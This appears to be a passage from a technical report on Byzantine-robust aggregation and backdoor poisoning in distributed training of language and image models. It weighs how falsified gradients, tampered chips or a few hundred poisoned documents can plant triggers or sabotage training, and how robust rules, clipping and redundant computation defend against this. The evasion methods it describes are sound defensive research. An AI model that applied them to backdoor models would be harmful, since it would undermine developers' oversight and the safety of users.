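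The same false gradients get past Krum, which picks the gradient closest to its neighbours, for a different reason. If the noise in honest gradients is independent and the model has d parameters, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2dσ². A false gradient that equals the average plus zσ in every parameter has no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest gradient is about (1 + z²)dσ². For any z below 1, the false gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another, so Krum selects it even if only one worker is corrupted. Additional corrupted workers that send identical copies make selection more likely, because the distance between copies is zero.

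### Accuracy lost under each rule

*A Little Is Enough* tested the recipe on two small image classifiers. One had about 80,000 parameters and recognised handwritten digits with 96.1% accuracy. The other had about a million parameters and reached 59.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In most tests, 12 of the 51 workers were corrupted, the maximum that Bulyan is designed to tolerate.

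On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers corrupted and a shift of 1σ, the model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean that keeps the values nearest the median. Under the plain average, it lost 28%. (These must be relative losses, since the model's accuracy without the attack was only 59.6%.) With 5% of the workers corrupted, the model still lost a third of its accuracy under Krum.

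Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean alone because its selection stage throws away honest gradients. That stage keeps 27 of the 51 gradients, and if all 12 false ones are among them, they make up 44% of the input to the second stage. The plain average did best because it dilutes the false gradients. In the test on digits, 24% of the workers sent gradients shifted by 1.5σ, which moved the average by only 0.36σ.

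### Planting a backdoor

An attacker who wants to sabotage training pushes every parameter as far as possible, but planting a backdoor takes particular changes, which the corrupted workers in the paper find by training. In each round, they estimate the average and σ from their own data. They then train a copy of the model on images that contain the trigger, with a penalty for moving any parameter far relative to its σ. Finally, they cut back any change that still exceeds 0.2σ and send the result.

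The trigger was a 5 × 5 square of bright pixels in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted the model to classify every image containing it as class 0. Again, 12 of the 51 workers were corrupted. The table gives ordinary accuracy and the share of triggered images that the model put in class 0.

| Rule | Accuracy: digits | Accuracy: CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success: digits | Backdoor success: CIFAR-10 |
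|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Plain average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

The backdoor worked under all three robust rules but largely failed under the plain average, which shrank the shift to about 0.05σ. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point on digits and by four to eight points on CIFAR-10. The paper argues that the CIFAR-10 drop would not alarm someone training for a new task without a known target accuracy. A team that had trained similar models before might well notice it.

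These results don't make the plain average safe. In another run on digits, the attacker allowed changes of up to 1σ and gave the backdoor more weight in training. The plain average then produced a model with 95.6% accuracy on ordinary inputs and a backdoor that worked every time. The attacker could also have one corrupted worker send an oversized gradient, in case the server uses a plain average, while the others stay within the spread. In a third test, the backdoor was a single training image with a false label. The model gave the attacker's label more than 95% of the time, and the paper reports no exception for plain averaging.

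None of this violates the robustness condition on κ. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted, no rule can have a κ below 12/27, or 0.44, and a κ of 0.44 allows an error of 0.67σ in every parameter. A rule with the best possible κ could therefore still let through the attacker's entire 0.2σ shift.

### An aggregate that points the wrong way

Guarantees of this kind limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, objected that gradient descent depends on the aggregate's direction. A small step lowers the error only if the aggregate and the true gradient have a positive inner product (an angle of less than 90 degrees between them). When the true gradient is short, an aggregate can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

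In their example for the median, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two corrupted workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest average but has the wrong sign, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

Krum fails in the same way when the false values are small. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three corrupted workers send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then returns the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of a false value are the other two false values and the honest 0 and 0.02, so it scores 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

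In both attacks, the corrupted workers send −ε times the honest average. The attack on the median uses a large ε, which puts every false value beyond the honest range. With 13 honest workers and 12 corrupted ones, the median is then the most extreme honest value on the attacker's side. Xie and colleagues prove that its expected sign is wrong whenever the true gradient is smaller than σ/√12, or 0.29σ, in every parameter. Because training shrinks the gradient but not the noise, a successful run eventually meets this condition. Their theorem for Krum applies only with more than 20 honest workers at ε = 1 and more than 884 at ε = 0.1, but Krum failed in practice with 14.

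Attacks on the median and on Krum were tested on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. With 12 corrupted workers, training under the median failed at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, and stalled even when the false gradients were all zero. With 11 corrupted, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but withstood the longer false gradients at ε = 10. This explains why Krum had passed its original tests, in which the attackers sent a very long reversed gradient.

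*Fall of Empires* proposes a stricter definition of robustness, which requires the inner product to be non-negative on average. This helps against sabotage, but a backdoor can satisfy it easily, because a change of any size at right angles to the honest gradient leaves the inner product the same.

### Momentum, clipping and the attacks that followed

Later researchers often treated the two attacks as variants of one. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both as an estimate of the true gradient plus a multiple of an attack vector. The vector is the negative of the standard deviations in one attack and the negative of the gradient in the other. Both attacks hide in gradient noise, so the natural defense was to reduce that noise.

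Karimireddy and colleagues ran the attack from *A Little Is Enough* against robust rules without momentum, and all of them, including centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy. Each worker used a batch of only 32 images, which favoured the attacker because small batches make honest gradients noisy. Worker momentum reduces this noise, and together with centered clipping it restored most of the lost accuracy.

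Clipping is also vulnerable, because its reference point is the previous aggregate, which the workers can compute. Özfatura and colleagues used this to design an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation, which positions its false vectors relative to that aggregate. If 12 of 128 workers stay just inside the clipping radius τ and all pull in the same direction, clipping leaves their vectors unchanged, and they shift the result by 0.09τ in every step.

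In image classification, the new attack reduced accuracy by up to 33%. It got past clipping, the geometric median and the trimmed mean. The attacker doesn't need to know which rule the server uses, but must know all the training data and be able to calculate every honest worker's momentum. The same paper proposes a modified defence that resists the attack in its experiments.

### Small errors in many parameters

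A small error of 0.15 in each of d parameters adds up to an error vector of length 0.15√d, which is 150 for a million parameters and about 4,700 for a billion. The noise in honest gradients also grows with √d, so the size of the error relative to the total spread does not depend on d, which is why d does not appear in the bounds on κ.

A better rule would use the fact that coordinated false gradients are all shifted in the same direction, while honest noise scatters in all directions. If the noise is independent, honest gradients vary by only about σ along any direction chosen in advance. A shift of 0.2σ in each of a million parameters moves the false gradients by 200σ along their shared direction, so they would stand out clearly there.

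Spectral filtering computes the direction in which the gradients vary most, discards or down-weights the gradients farthest out along it, and repeats until the largest variance falls below a threshold. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, call such rules strong. If a share ε of the gradients is false, the error is at most proportional to √ε times the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients in any direction. For the median, trimmed mean and geometric median, which they call weak, the limit is proportional to √(εd), where d is the number of dimensions of the gradient.

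Finding the direction is slow. Exact methods take time proportional to d³, where d is the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that a single processor core needs about 150 seconds for 10,000 parameters. Language models have billions, so practical versions split the gradient into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

Their attack, HiDRA, exploits the chunks. Within a chunk, the threshold has to be well above the honest variance, or the filter would throw away honest gradients. The attacker places all the false gradients together, just close enough to keep the variance below the threshold, and the filter removes none of them. With c chunks and a threshold ξ, the total error is at least

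√(εc) · √(ξ / (ε + (1 − ε)²))

When 20% of the workers are corrupted and the threshold is set at the usual level, about 4.5 times the honest variance, the error in each chunk is roughly one honest standard deviation. The errors in different chunks are perpendicular, so the total error grows as √c, where c is the number of chunks. A model with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks, and its total error is about 18 times that of a single chunk. With a billion parameters, there would be a million chunks and the total error would be 1,000 times that of a single chunk.

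The experiments matched the formula closely. With 20 of 100 workers corrupted, HiDRA reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 94% to 7% under chunked filtering. Accuracy fell by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks, including inner product manipulation, reduced accuracy by less than 5%. With only 5% of workers corrupted, HiDRA still reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74%.

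HiDRA is a sabotage attack in which the attacker can choose any direction within a chunk. Choudhary and colleagues did not test backdoors, though they believe the idea would carry over. They concede that HiDRA isn't stealthy and that a defence built to look for its signature could detect it.

### A filter that needs no chunks

Two of the same researchers co-wrote a reply, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). It presents RandEigen, whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. RandEigen first compresses each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients. For a model with 134 million parameters, this leaves about 2,000 numbers per worker. It then estimates the direction of greatest variance in the compressed data and removes gradients at random, with those farther out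 more likely to be removed.

RandEigen also has no fixed threshold that an attacker could stay just below. It stops when the largest variance hardly changes from one round to the next, or when it has removed the maximum number of gradients. The table shows some results with 20% of the workers corrupted. BERT, the language model in the tests, classified film reviews as positive or negative.

| Attack | Measure | Plain average | Chunked filtering | RandEigen |
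|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDRA on digits | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| HiDRA on BERT | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| Targeted misclassification on digits | Attack success | 100% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Backdoor word in BERT | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by less than two points. It was about 15 times faster than filtering with chunks of 1,000 parameters, and more than 300 times faster with chunks of about 9,000. It worked with up to a third of the workers corrupted, although the proof only covers cases where less than a twelfth are.

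RandEigen's "dimension-independent" error bound is weaker for a large cluster than that phrase suggests. The bound is √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the largest standard deviation of the clean gradients in any direction, or about 123 times for 10 corrupted workers out of 128. Because 128 gradients can differ from their average in at most 127 independent directions, the largest variance in any direction is at least 1/127 of the total, however many parameters the model has. The error bound is therefore at least 11 times the typical distance of a clean gradient from the average, compared with 0.78 times for the old trimmed-mean bound. The multiple also increases as the number of attackers falls, which shows that the proof is loose and that the case for RandEigen depends on its experiments.

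Those experiments mostly featured attacks that produce conspicuous gradients. Lee and colleagues note that false gradients are often much larger than clean ones, and say the defence is not meant to cover attacks that bias each step only slightly. The backdoor from *A Little Is Enough* could be one such attack. A false gradient that differs from the average by 0.2σ in each parameter is only a fifth as far from the average as a typical honest gradient, so a filter that removes distant gradients would remove honest ones first.

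With few workers, the shared direction is also hard to find. Suppose 12 of 128 workers send identical copies of the average plus a shift of zσ in each of the d parameters, and the honest noise is independent. The copies add about 0.085 · z²dσ² to the variance along their shared direction. A single honest gradient adds about dσ²/128 along the direction of its own noise, because it lies so far from the average. For z below about 0.3, the honest noise is larger, and the filter checks the wrong direction. Real gradient noise is not spread evenly over all parameters, so 0.3 is only a rough guide. A separate check for gradients that are identical or unusually close to the average would expose these copies, but an attacker who expected it could add some noise.

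### What the attacker must know and control

Most attacks in the literature require an attacker who can read every honest gradient before sending a false one, including those of Xie and colleagues and of Özfatura and colleagues. *A Little Is Enough* describes an attack that doesn't need this access. When engineers shuffle one dataset across all workers, the corrupted workers' gradients have nearly the same average and spread as everyone else's, so the attacker can estimate both from those gradients alone. Choudhary and colleagues tested HiDRA with and without access to the honest gradients. When the attackers saw only their own 20% of the gradients, accuracy under chunked filtering still fell by 86 points on digits and 65 on clothing images, almost as much as with full access. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 26 points instead of 62.

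An altered accelerator would have about as much information as these weaker attackers, and in one respect more, because it computes its own gradient and receives the finished aggregate after every step. By recording the difference between the two over many steps, it could estimate σ for each parameter on that chip. It cannot get the current step's average in time, but with worker momentum the average changes slowly, so the last one is a good substitute. Altered chips in different replicas all receive the same aggregate, so if they carry the same stored instructions, they can calculate the same false value without exchanging messages.

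The harder requirement for an attacker is having enough altered chips. In a cluster of 16,384 chips where 128 chips share each replica, a rule that treats every parameter separately compares 128 values, each from a different chip. If only one is false, the formula for hiding a change gives the attacker practically no room. To have 12 false values for every parameter, the attacker would need 12 altered chips in each of 128 slices, or 1,536 in total. Changing the parameters in only one slice would take just 12, but they would have to be in matching positions in different replicas.

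An attacker can falsify a gradient with fewer tampered chips by using false activations, because one chip can distort the calculations of its whole replica. Twelve chips could then produce 12 false gradients. But the attacker would have to find activations that make the other chips compute exactly the small change required, and none of these experiments tested that.

A network card can alter the values its own server sends, so it can influence part of one replica. A switch could be far more useful to an attacker. *A Little Is Enough* notes that controlling the communication between workers and the server is enough for its attack. A switch on that path could read many workers' gradients and rewrite several of them if the traffic is neither encrypted nor authenticated. To use the current average, it would have to hold packets until the other workers' values arrived, but it could avoid this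 delay by using the previous step's average. An aggregating switch doesn't need to do this because it can falsify the sum directly.

The 2019 attacks are also much weaker when few workers are corrupted. Choudhary and colleagues cite a later study which found that inner product manipulation and similar attacks barely affect training when fewer than 1% of workers are corrupted. That result is about accuracy, so it may not apply to backdoors, which can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

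## How little gradient influence does a backdoor need?

*A Little Is Enough* planted its backdoors with 12 of 51 workers sending false gradients in every step. Studies of poisoned training data suggest that much less influence can be enough. A language model can learn a simple backdoor from a few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of tokens, and the gradients from those documents are a tiny part of what all-reduce sums. A chip that could insert such gradients would not have to scale them up, and it might not need tampered chips in other replicas.

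### One poisoned sequence in 1,024

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a cluster has 128 replicas and each one processes 8 sequences (stretches of text) per step, which makes 1,024 sequences in all. Each replica averages the gradients of its 8 sequences, and all-reduce then averages the replicas. If one sequence is poisoned and has gradient p, its replica sends

g = (h₁ + … + h₇ + p) / 8

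where the h's are the gradients of the seven clean sequences. The poisoned sequence supplies 1/8 of that replica's gradient and 1/1,024 of the final average, or just under 0.1%.

To compare this with ordinary noise, suppose the sequences are independent and a clean sequence's gradient typically lies a distance s from the mean. The average over the step's 1,024 sequences then has a random error of about s/32, because √1,024 = 32. A poisoned sequence at the same distance from the mean shifts the average by s/1,024, which is 32 times smaller than the noise.

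A push this small can still matter because it keeps its direction from step to step while the noise cancels out, as with the coordinated shifts in *A Little Is Enough*. Clean text without the trigger does little to oppose it.

### A correct gradient for a different batch

A poisoned batch produces a valid gradient, the same one that honest hardware would compute from that batch. An aggregation rule receives only the gradients, so it cannot be used to check whether a replica trained on the text that the engineers sent it.

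The rule could still reject a gradient for being unusual, but a poisoned replica's gradient may be little farther from the mean than a clean replica's. If the poisoned sequence's gradient lies k times as far from the mean as a typical clean one, the squared distance of its replica's gradient from the mean is about (7 + k²)s²/64. With k = 1, this is s²/8, the same as for a clean replica. The squared distance doubles at k = 3, and a clean replica that happened to draw a page in a rare language might be just as far from the mean.

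Krum discards most of the gradients, but this may do little to reduce a poisoned sequence's influence. If the affected replica looks ordinary, Krum picks it about once in 128 steps, and in those steps the poisoned sequence has a weight of 1/8. Its expected weight is 1/128 × 1/8, or 1/1,024, the same as under the plain average.

Poisoned gradients can still stand out. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) compares the length and direction of poisoned and clean gradients, and predicts that attacks that ruin the whole model will produce long gradients pointing the opposite way from clean ones. A backdoor may also be conspicuous when the model first trains on it, because a response to which the model assigns very low probability produces a large error and therefore a large gradient.

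### Turning false gradients into data

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who can poison data can produce a false gradient by training on the poisoned data. The converse, that every false gradient has a dataset that would do the same harm, is much less obvious.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that poisoned data can match false gradients in one setting. Users train a common model together while each keeps a personal one, and every loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). For any target model, a user can steer the common model to the target with false gradients that converge over time if and only if the user can bring the common model as close as desired to the target with a dataset. The proof uses an intermediate attack in which the user reports a false personal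 model. Converging false gradients have the same final effect as a fixed false model, and a user can get the system to learn that false model by supplying enough data consistent with it. This last step requires an algorithm that always recovers a user's model from enough data.

Poisoned data imitate malicious gradients less closely in neural networks, which are not convex. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) searched at every training step for images whose gradients came close to those of known gradient attacks. Each of their CIFAR-10 images contains 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so for many malicious gradients no image produces an exact match. With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, poisoning 1% of the images made three out of four runs collapse.

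Under Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update, the poisoned images only slowed training. Even when they made up 20% of the data, the best accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%. When the attacker sent malicious gradients directly, corrupting just 1% of the contributions cut accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing. An attacker can therefore do more damage by controlling gradients than by controlling data.

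The same experiments tested whether Multi-Krum could filter out the poisoned images. The rule was set to tolerate 10% false contributions, so it kept a little under 90% of what it received. When the images imitated the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, it kept 92% of them at a poison rate of 1% and 91% at a rate of 5%, no better than chance. It rejected nearly all the images designed to reverse training, at least at those low rates. All of these attacks were meant to wreck the classifier, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how well Multi-Krum would filter out a quiet backdoor.

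In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used a related idea to teach language models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters a secret response to a secret prompt, although that pair never appeared in the training text. The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and worked because their gradients resembled the gradient of the secret pair. Benchmark scores hardly changed.

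The purpose was to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on it, so the secret response, a short random string, only had to rank among the model's most likely next tokens. The poison was also easy to detect. In the preprint of the same work, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) report that a standard text-quality classifier flagged every poisoned text. A chip that altered the gradient itself would leave no such text in the dataset.

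Bareilles and colleagues conclude from this line of work that robust aggregation matters even for training on a single machine. Whether it does depends on which gradients the rule compares. If the rule receives one gradient per replica, the poisoned sequence's gradient is already combined with those of seven clean sequences.

### A few hundred documents, whatever the size of the model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (260 billion tokens for the largest), and also trained the two smallest sizes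 on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text.

The backdoor was narrow and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 200. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

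Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the Llama experiments, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made the attack less efficient. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, spreading the poisoned examples thinly across batches would do little to weaken the attack.

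Anthropic limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a more harmful behaviour in smaller models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The table converts the poison rates in these experiments to equivalents for the illustrative cluster, counting by share of tokens.

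| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned share | Equivalent at 1,024 sequences a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 0.00016% | One sequence in about 600 steps |
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million | Gibberish | 0.0035% | One in about 28 steps |
| Bouaziz and colleagues, up to 1.4 billion | Secret response ranked as likely | Under 0.005% | At most one in about 20 steps |
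| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, lowest rate with any success | Attacker's command | 0.0005% | One in about 200 steps |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, main result | Attacker's command | 0.1% | One in every step |

In the top row, a single replica could supply all the poison. It would process about 4,800 sequences in 600 steps, and one of those sequences would be poisoned. A robust aggregation rule configured to tolerate one corrupted worker would receive honest gradients from that worker in 599 of the 600 steps.

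### Clipping, noise and outvoting

Clipping was an early defence against backdoors, and it works well when the attacker has to enlarge its update to succeed. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) simulated 3,383 users training a digit recogniser together, with 30 taking part in each round. One attacker per round tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s, and multiplied its update by about 30 to outweigh the other 29 users.

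The server shortened every update that exceeded a set length. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a small amount of random noise helped. The attack was also weaker when fewer than 1% of users were malicious, and when it covered the handwriting of more people. Honest users' correctly labelled 7s could undo some of the damage, but they would not counteract a trigger that never appears in clean data.

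A poisoned sequence can work without having its contribution multiplied by 30. It barely increases the norm of its replica's gradient, so a limit on each replica's norm would seldom affect it. Engineers could clip each sequence's gradient separately, but a poisoned sequence within the limit would keep its 1/1,024 share. Any added noise would have to be large enough to hide the combined effect of all the poisoned sequences. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example can change a model much, formally guarantees this kind of protection, but in its simplest form the guarantee is 250 times weaker for 250 examples than for one.

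Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested rules that exclude whole participants in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models with ten participants, called clients. All the clients were honest, but some held poisoned data from outside. When every client's data contained 2% poison, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time, and at 10% it worked 93% to 99.5% of the time. The distribution of the poison mattered as much as the amount. With 10% poison in one client's data and none elsewhere, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time, but with four such clients it worked more than 60% of the time.

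Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a signal that adds up across clients. They measured how much of the combined update points in the backdoor's direction relative to the rest. The ratio rose quickly early in training, peaked, and then fell, because a model that has learned the backdoor makes few errors on poisoned examples and gets almost no further gradient from them. The affected clients' updates then look like those of other clients. A defender could not easily use this measurement to detect the attack, since computing it requires knowing which clients hold poisoned data.

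The results are more favourable to existing defences than the abstract, which calls them "fundamentally ineffective". Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the backdoor's success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and they lowered accuracy by one or two points. The third defence, FoundationFL, did not keep the backdoor's success near zero, and all three failed once most clients had poisoned data.

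These encouraging results come from a setting that is easier to defend than a cluster with one bad replica. Each client sent the result of a full pass over its data, in which the poison accumulates and the noise partly cancels. A replica in a data centre sends a gradient after every batch, so the rule has to work from one poisoned sequence at a time. Worker momentum would recover some of the defender's advantage if the poison came often, but hardly any if it came once in 600 steps.

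### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it on human preferences and often add reinforcement learning. Any of these stages might erase a backdoor planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test realistic post-training.

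*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that clean fine-tuning entirely removed a simple backdoor from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and left less than 5% of it in a 1-billion-parameter model. An optimized version survived almost completely. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter agent and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not lower these rates further, and they ended at 44% and 55%.

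Backdoors from pretraining seem at least as durable. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that with 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, and that a simple denial-of-service attack persisted with only 0.001% poisoned. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, a trigger made of ordinary-looking text worked for 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts triggers the command, so the rate per attempt is lower.

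At the end of the same pipeline, the attack's success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one, so the attack worked better on larger models. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, reaching only 10.5% in the largest model. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean one.

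Later training therefore removes some backdoors, but not reliably. It would be even less reliable against tampered hardware if the developer ran the later stages on the same chips, because the chips might corrupt those stages too.

### What an altered chip would have to know

Someone who posts poisoned documents on the web has a large advantage over someone who tampers with a chip, because the developer's own software turns the documents into the right gradient for whatever model is in training. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the model's architecture, its tokenizer or the machines.

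A chip that falsified the gradient directly would have to do that conversion itself, but it holds long sequences of unlabelled numbers. Which parameter each number belongs to depends on the model's design, how engineers divided the model among chips and the order in which the software packs gradients for sending. All of these can change between training runs, while the chip's circuits are fixed at manufacture. When 128 chips share a replica, each also holds only its own slice, and the change that produces a given behaviour may be spread across many slices.

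Altering the training text in the chip's memory would avoid much of this, because the normal arithmetic would then put the gradient in the right order. But the chip would have to identify the text, stay consistent with the other chips in its replica, and have the poisoned text available. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment total 420,000 tokens, or about a megabyte. A poisoning rate of 0.1% over 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or more than 200 megabytes. The circuit in *Evil from Within* needed only 30 changed parameters.

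Accidental corruption is a much smaller backdoor risk than deliberate tampering because it isn't directed at a particular trigger. In a model with d parameters, a random error of length L has a component of only about L/√d along any direction chosen beforehand. For a billion parameters, that is roughly L/32,000, and its sign varies from one error to the next. Faults like those in ByteDance's GPUs therefore mostly add noise and are extremely unlikely to teach a model a trigger.

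Demonstrated attacks have overcome the knowledge problem with help from outside the chip. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier gave their attacker the current weights, the update rule, the aggregation rule and data similar to the real training set. The software extension in *(A)iSpy* needed an accomplice with access to the training data, and the circuit in *Evil from Within* needed someone to program it after installation. A hardware attacker trying to steer a language model's training would probably need a similar channel, such as a firmware update or a person inside the company, to get information about the model to the chips.

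## Can computing each gradient on several workers expose a false one?

Two workers that start from the same weights and process the same batch should return the same gradient. If training is deterministic, so that healthy hardware gives bit-identical results, any difference indicates a fault or tampering. A robust rule can miss a small change because it compares gradients from different batches, which differ naturally.

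Copies of one honest gradient have no spread, so the robustness condition permits no error. A shift of 0.11σ, which was practically undetectable among gradients from 128 different batches, is as easy to detect among copies as a shift of 100σ. Comparing copies also exposes a chip that trains on its own poisoned text, because the other worker used the batch the engineers sent. It misses poison already in the dataset, since both workers compute the same correct gradient from it.

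### The number of copies

If f workers are corrupted and the server does not know which, at least f + 1 workers must compute each gradient to guarantee that a false one is detected. If only f workers compute it, all of them could be corrupted and send the same false value. Adding one more ensures that at least one is honest, so a false value always causes a disagreement.

Correcting a false gradient takes more copies than detecting one. With 2f copies, f false ones could match each other, as the f honest ones would, and the server could not tell which value is correct. One more honest copy gives the correct value a majority, so guaranteed correction takes 2f + 1 copies.

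Suppose at most one worker is faulty (f = 1). Three workers compute the gradient (1, 2, 0, 1), but the second sends (1, 2, 0, 1.001). From the first two copies, the server can tell that one is wrong but not which. The third copy matches the first, which identifies the second worker as the faulty one. The server could also request the third copy only after a disagreement, which would require little more than twice the ordinary computation instead of three times.

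The guarantee requires more redundant computation as f grows. With f = 12 corrupted replicas out of 128, correction takes 25 copies of every gradient, so the cluster would process about five different batches per step instead of 128. Detection takes 13 copies, which leaves about ten batches.

### DRACO: exact recovery

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that if up to f workers may send false results, at least 2f + 1 workers must compute each gradient for the server to always recover the exact sum. It gives two schemes that achieve this minimum. In the simpler one, workers are divided into groups of 2f + 1. Each worker in a group computes the same gradients and sends their sum, and the server takes a majority vote within the group.

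The other scheme arranges the batches in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones. The worker sends a single weighted sum of its gradients. Chen and colleagues choose the weights so that, after the server applies a Fourier transform across the workers' messages, 2f of the resulting values are zero if every message is correct. Nonzero values in those positions come from false messages, and their pattern shows which workers sent them, much as an error-correcting code locates damaged symbols. In practice, rounding would also leave small nonzero values there, so a tiny change might go unnoticed, a weakness the voting scheme doesn't have.

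In tests with 45 workers, up to five of which sent reversed or constant gradients, training always converged with DRACO but sometimes failed to converge with the geometric median. The table shows the time per step, in seconds, for a large image classifier when five workers sent constant gradients.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
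| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, voting | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, circular | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |

DRACO's voting scheme took only 2.3 times as long as plain averaging, although its workers took almost 13 times as long to compute gradients. The total rose much less because the network was slow and communication already took most of the time. In a cluster that spends most of its time on computation, the slowdown would be closer to elevenfold, since the scheme computes each gradient eleven times.

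### DETOX: a vote, then a robust rule

The 2f + 1 bound covers the worst case, in which all the corrupted workers are assigned the same gradient. If they are scattered at random, small groups usually contain an honest majority. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the workers into random groups of, say, three, takes a majority vote in each group, and passes the winning gradients to a robust aggregation rule.

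With 12 of 128 replicas corrupted, on average about one of the 42 groups of three would have a corrupted majority. Voting therefore reduces the corrupted share of the rule's inputs from 9% to about 2%, but it triples the computation. Rajput and colleagues prove that the number of false votes shrinks exponentially as the groups grow, though for groups larger than three the proof requires fewer than one worker in 40 to be corrupted.

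They tested DETOX with five corrupted workers out of 45, using the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
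| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

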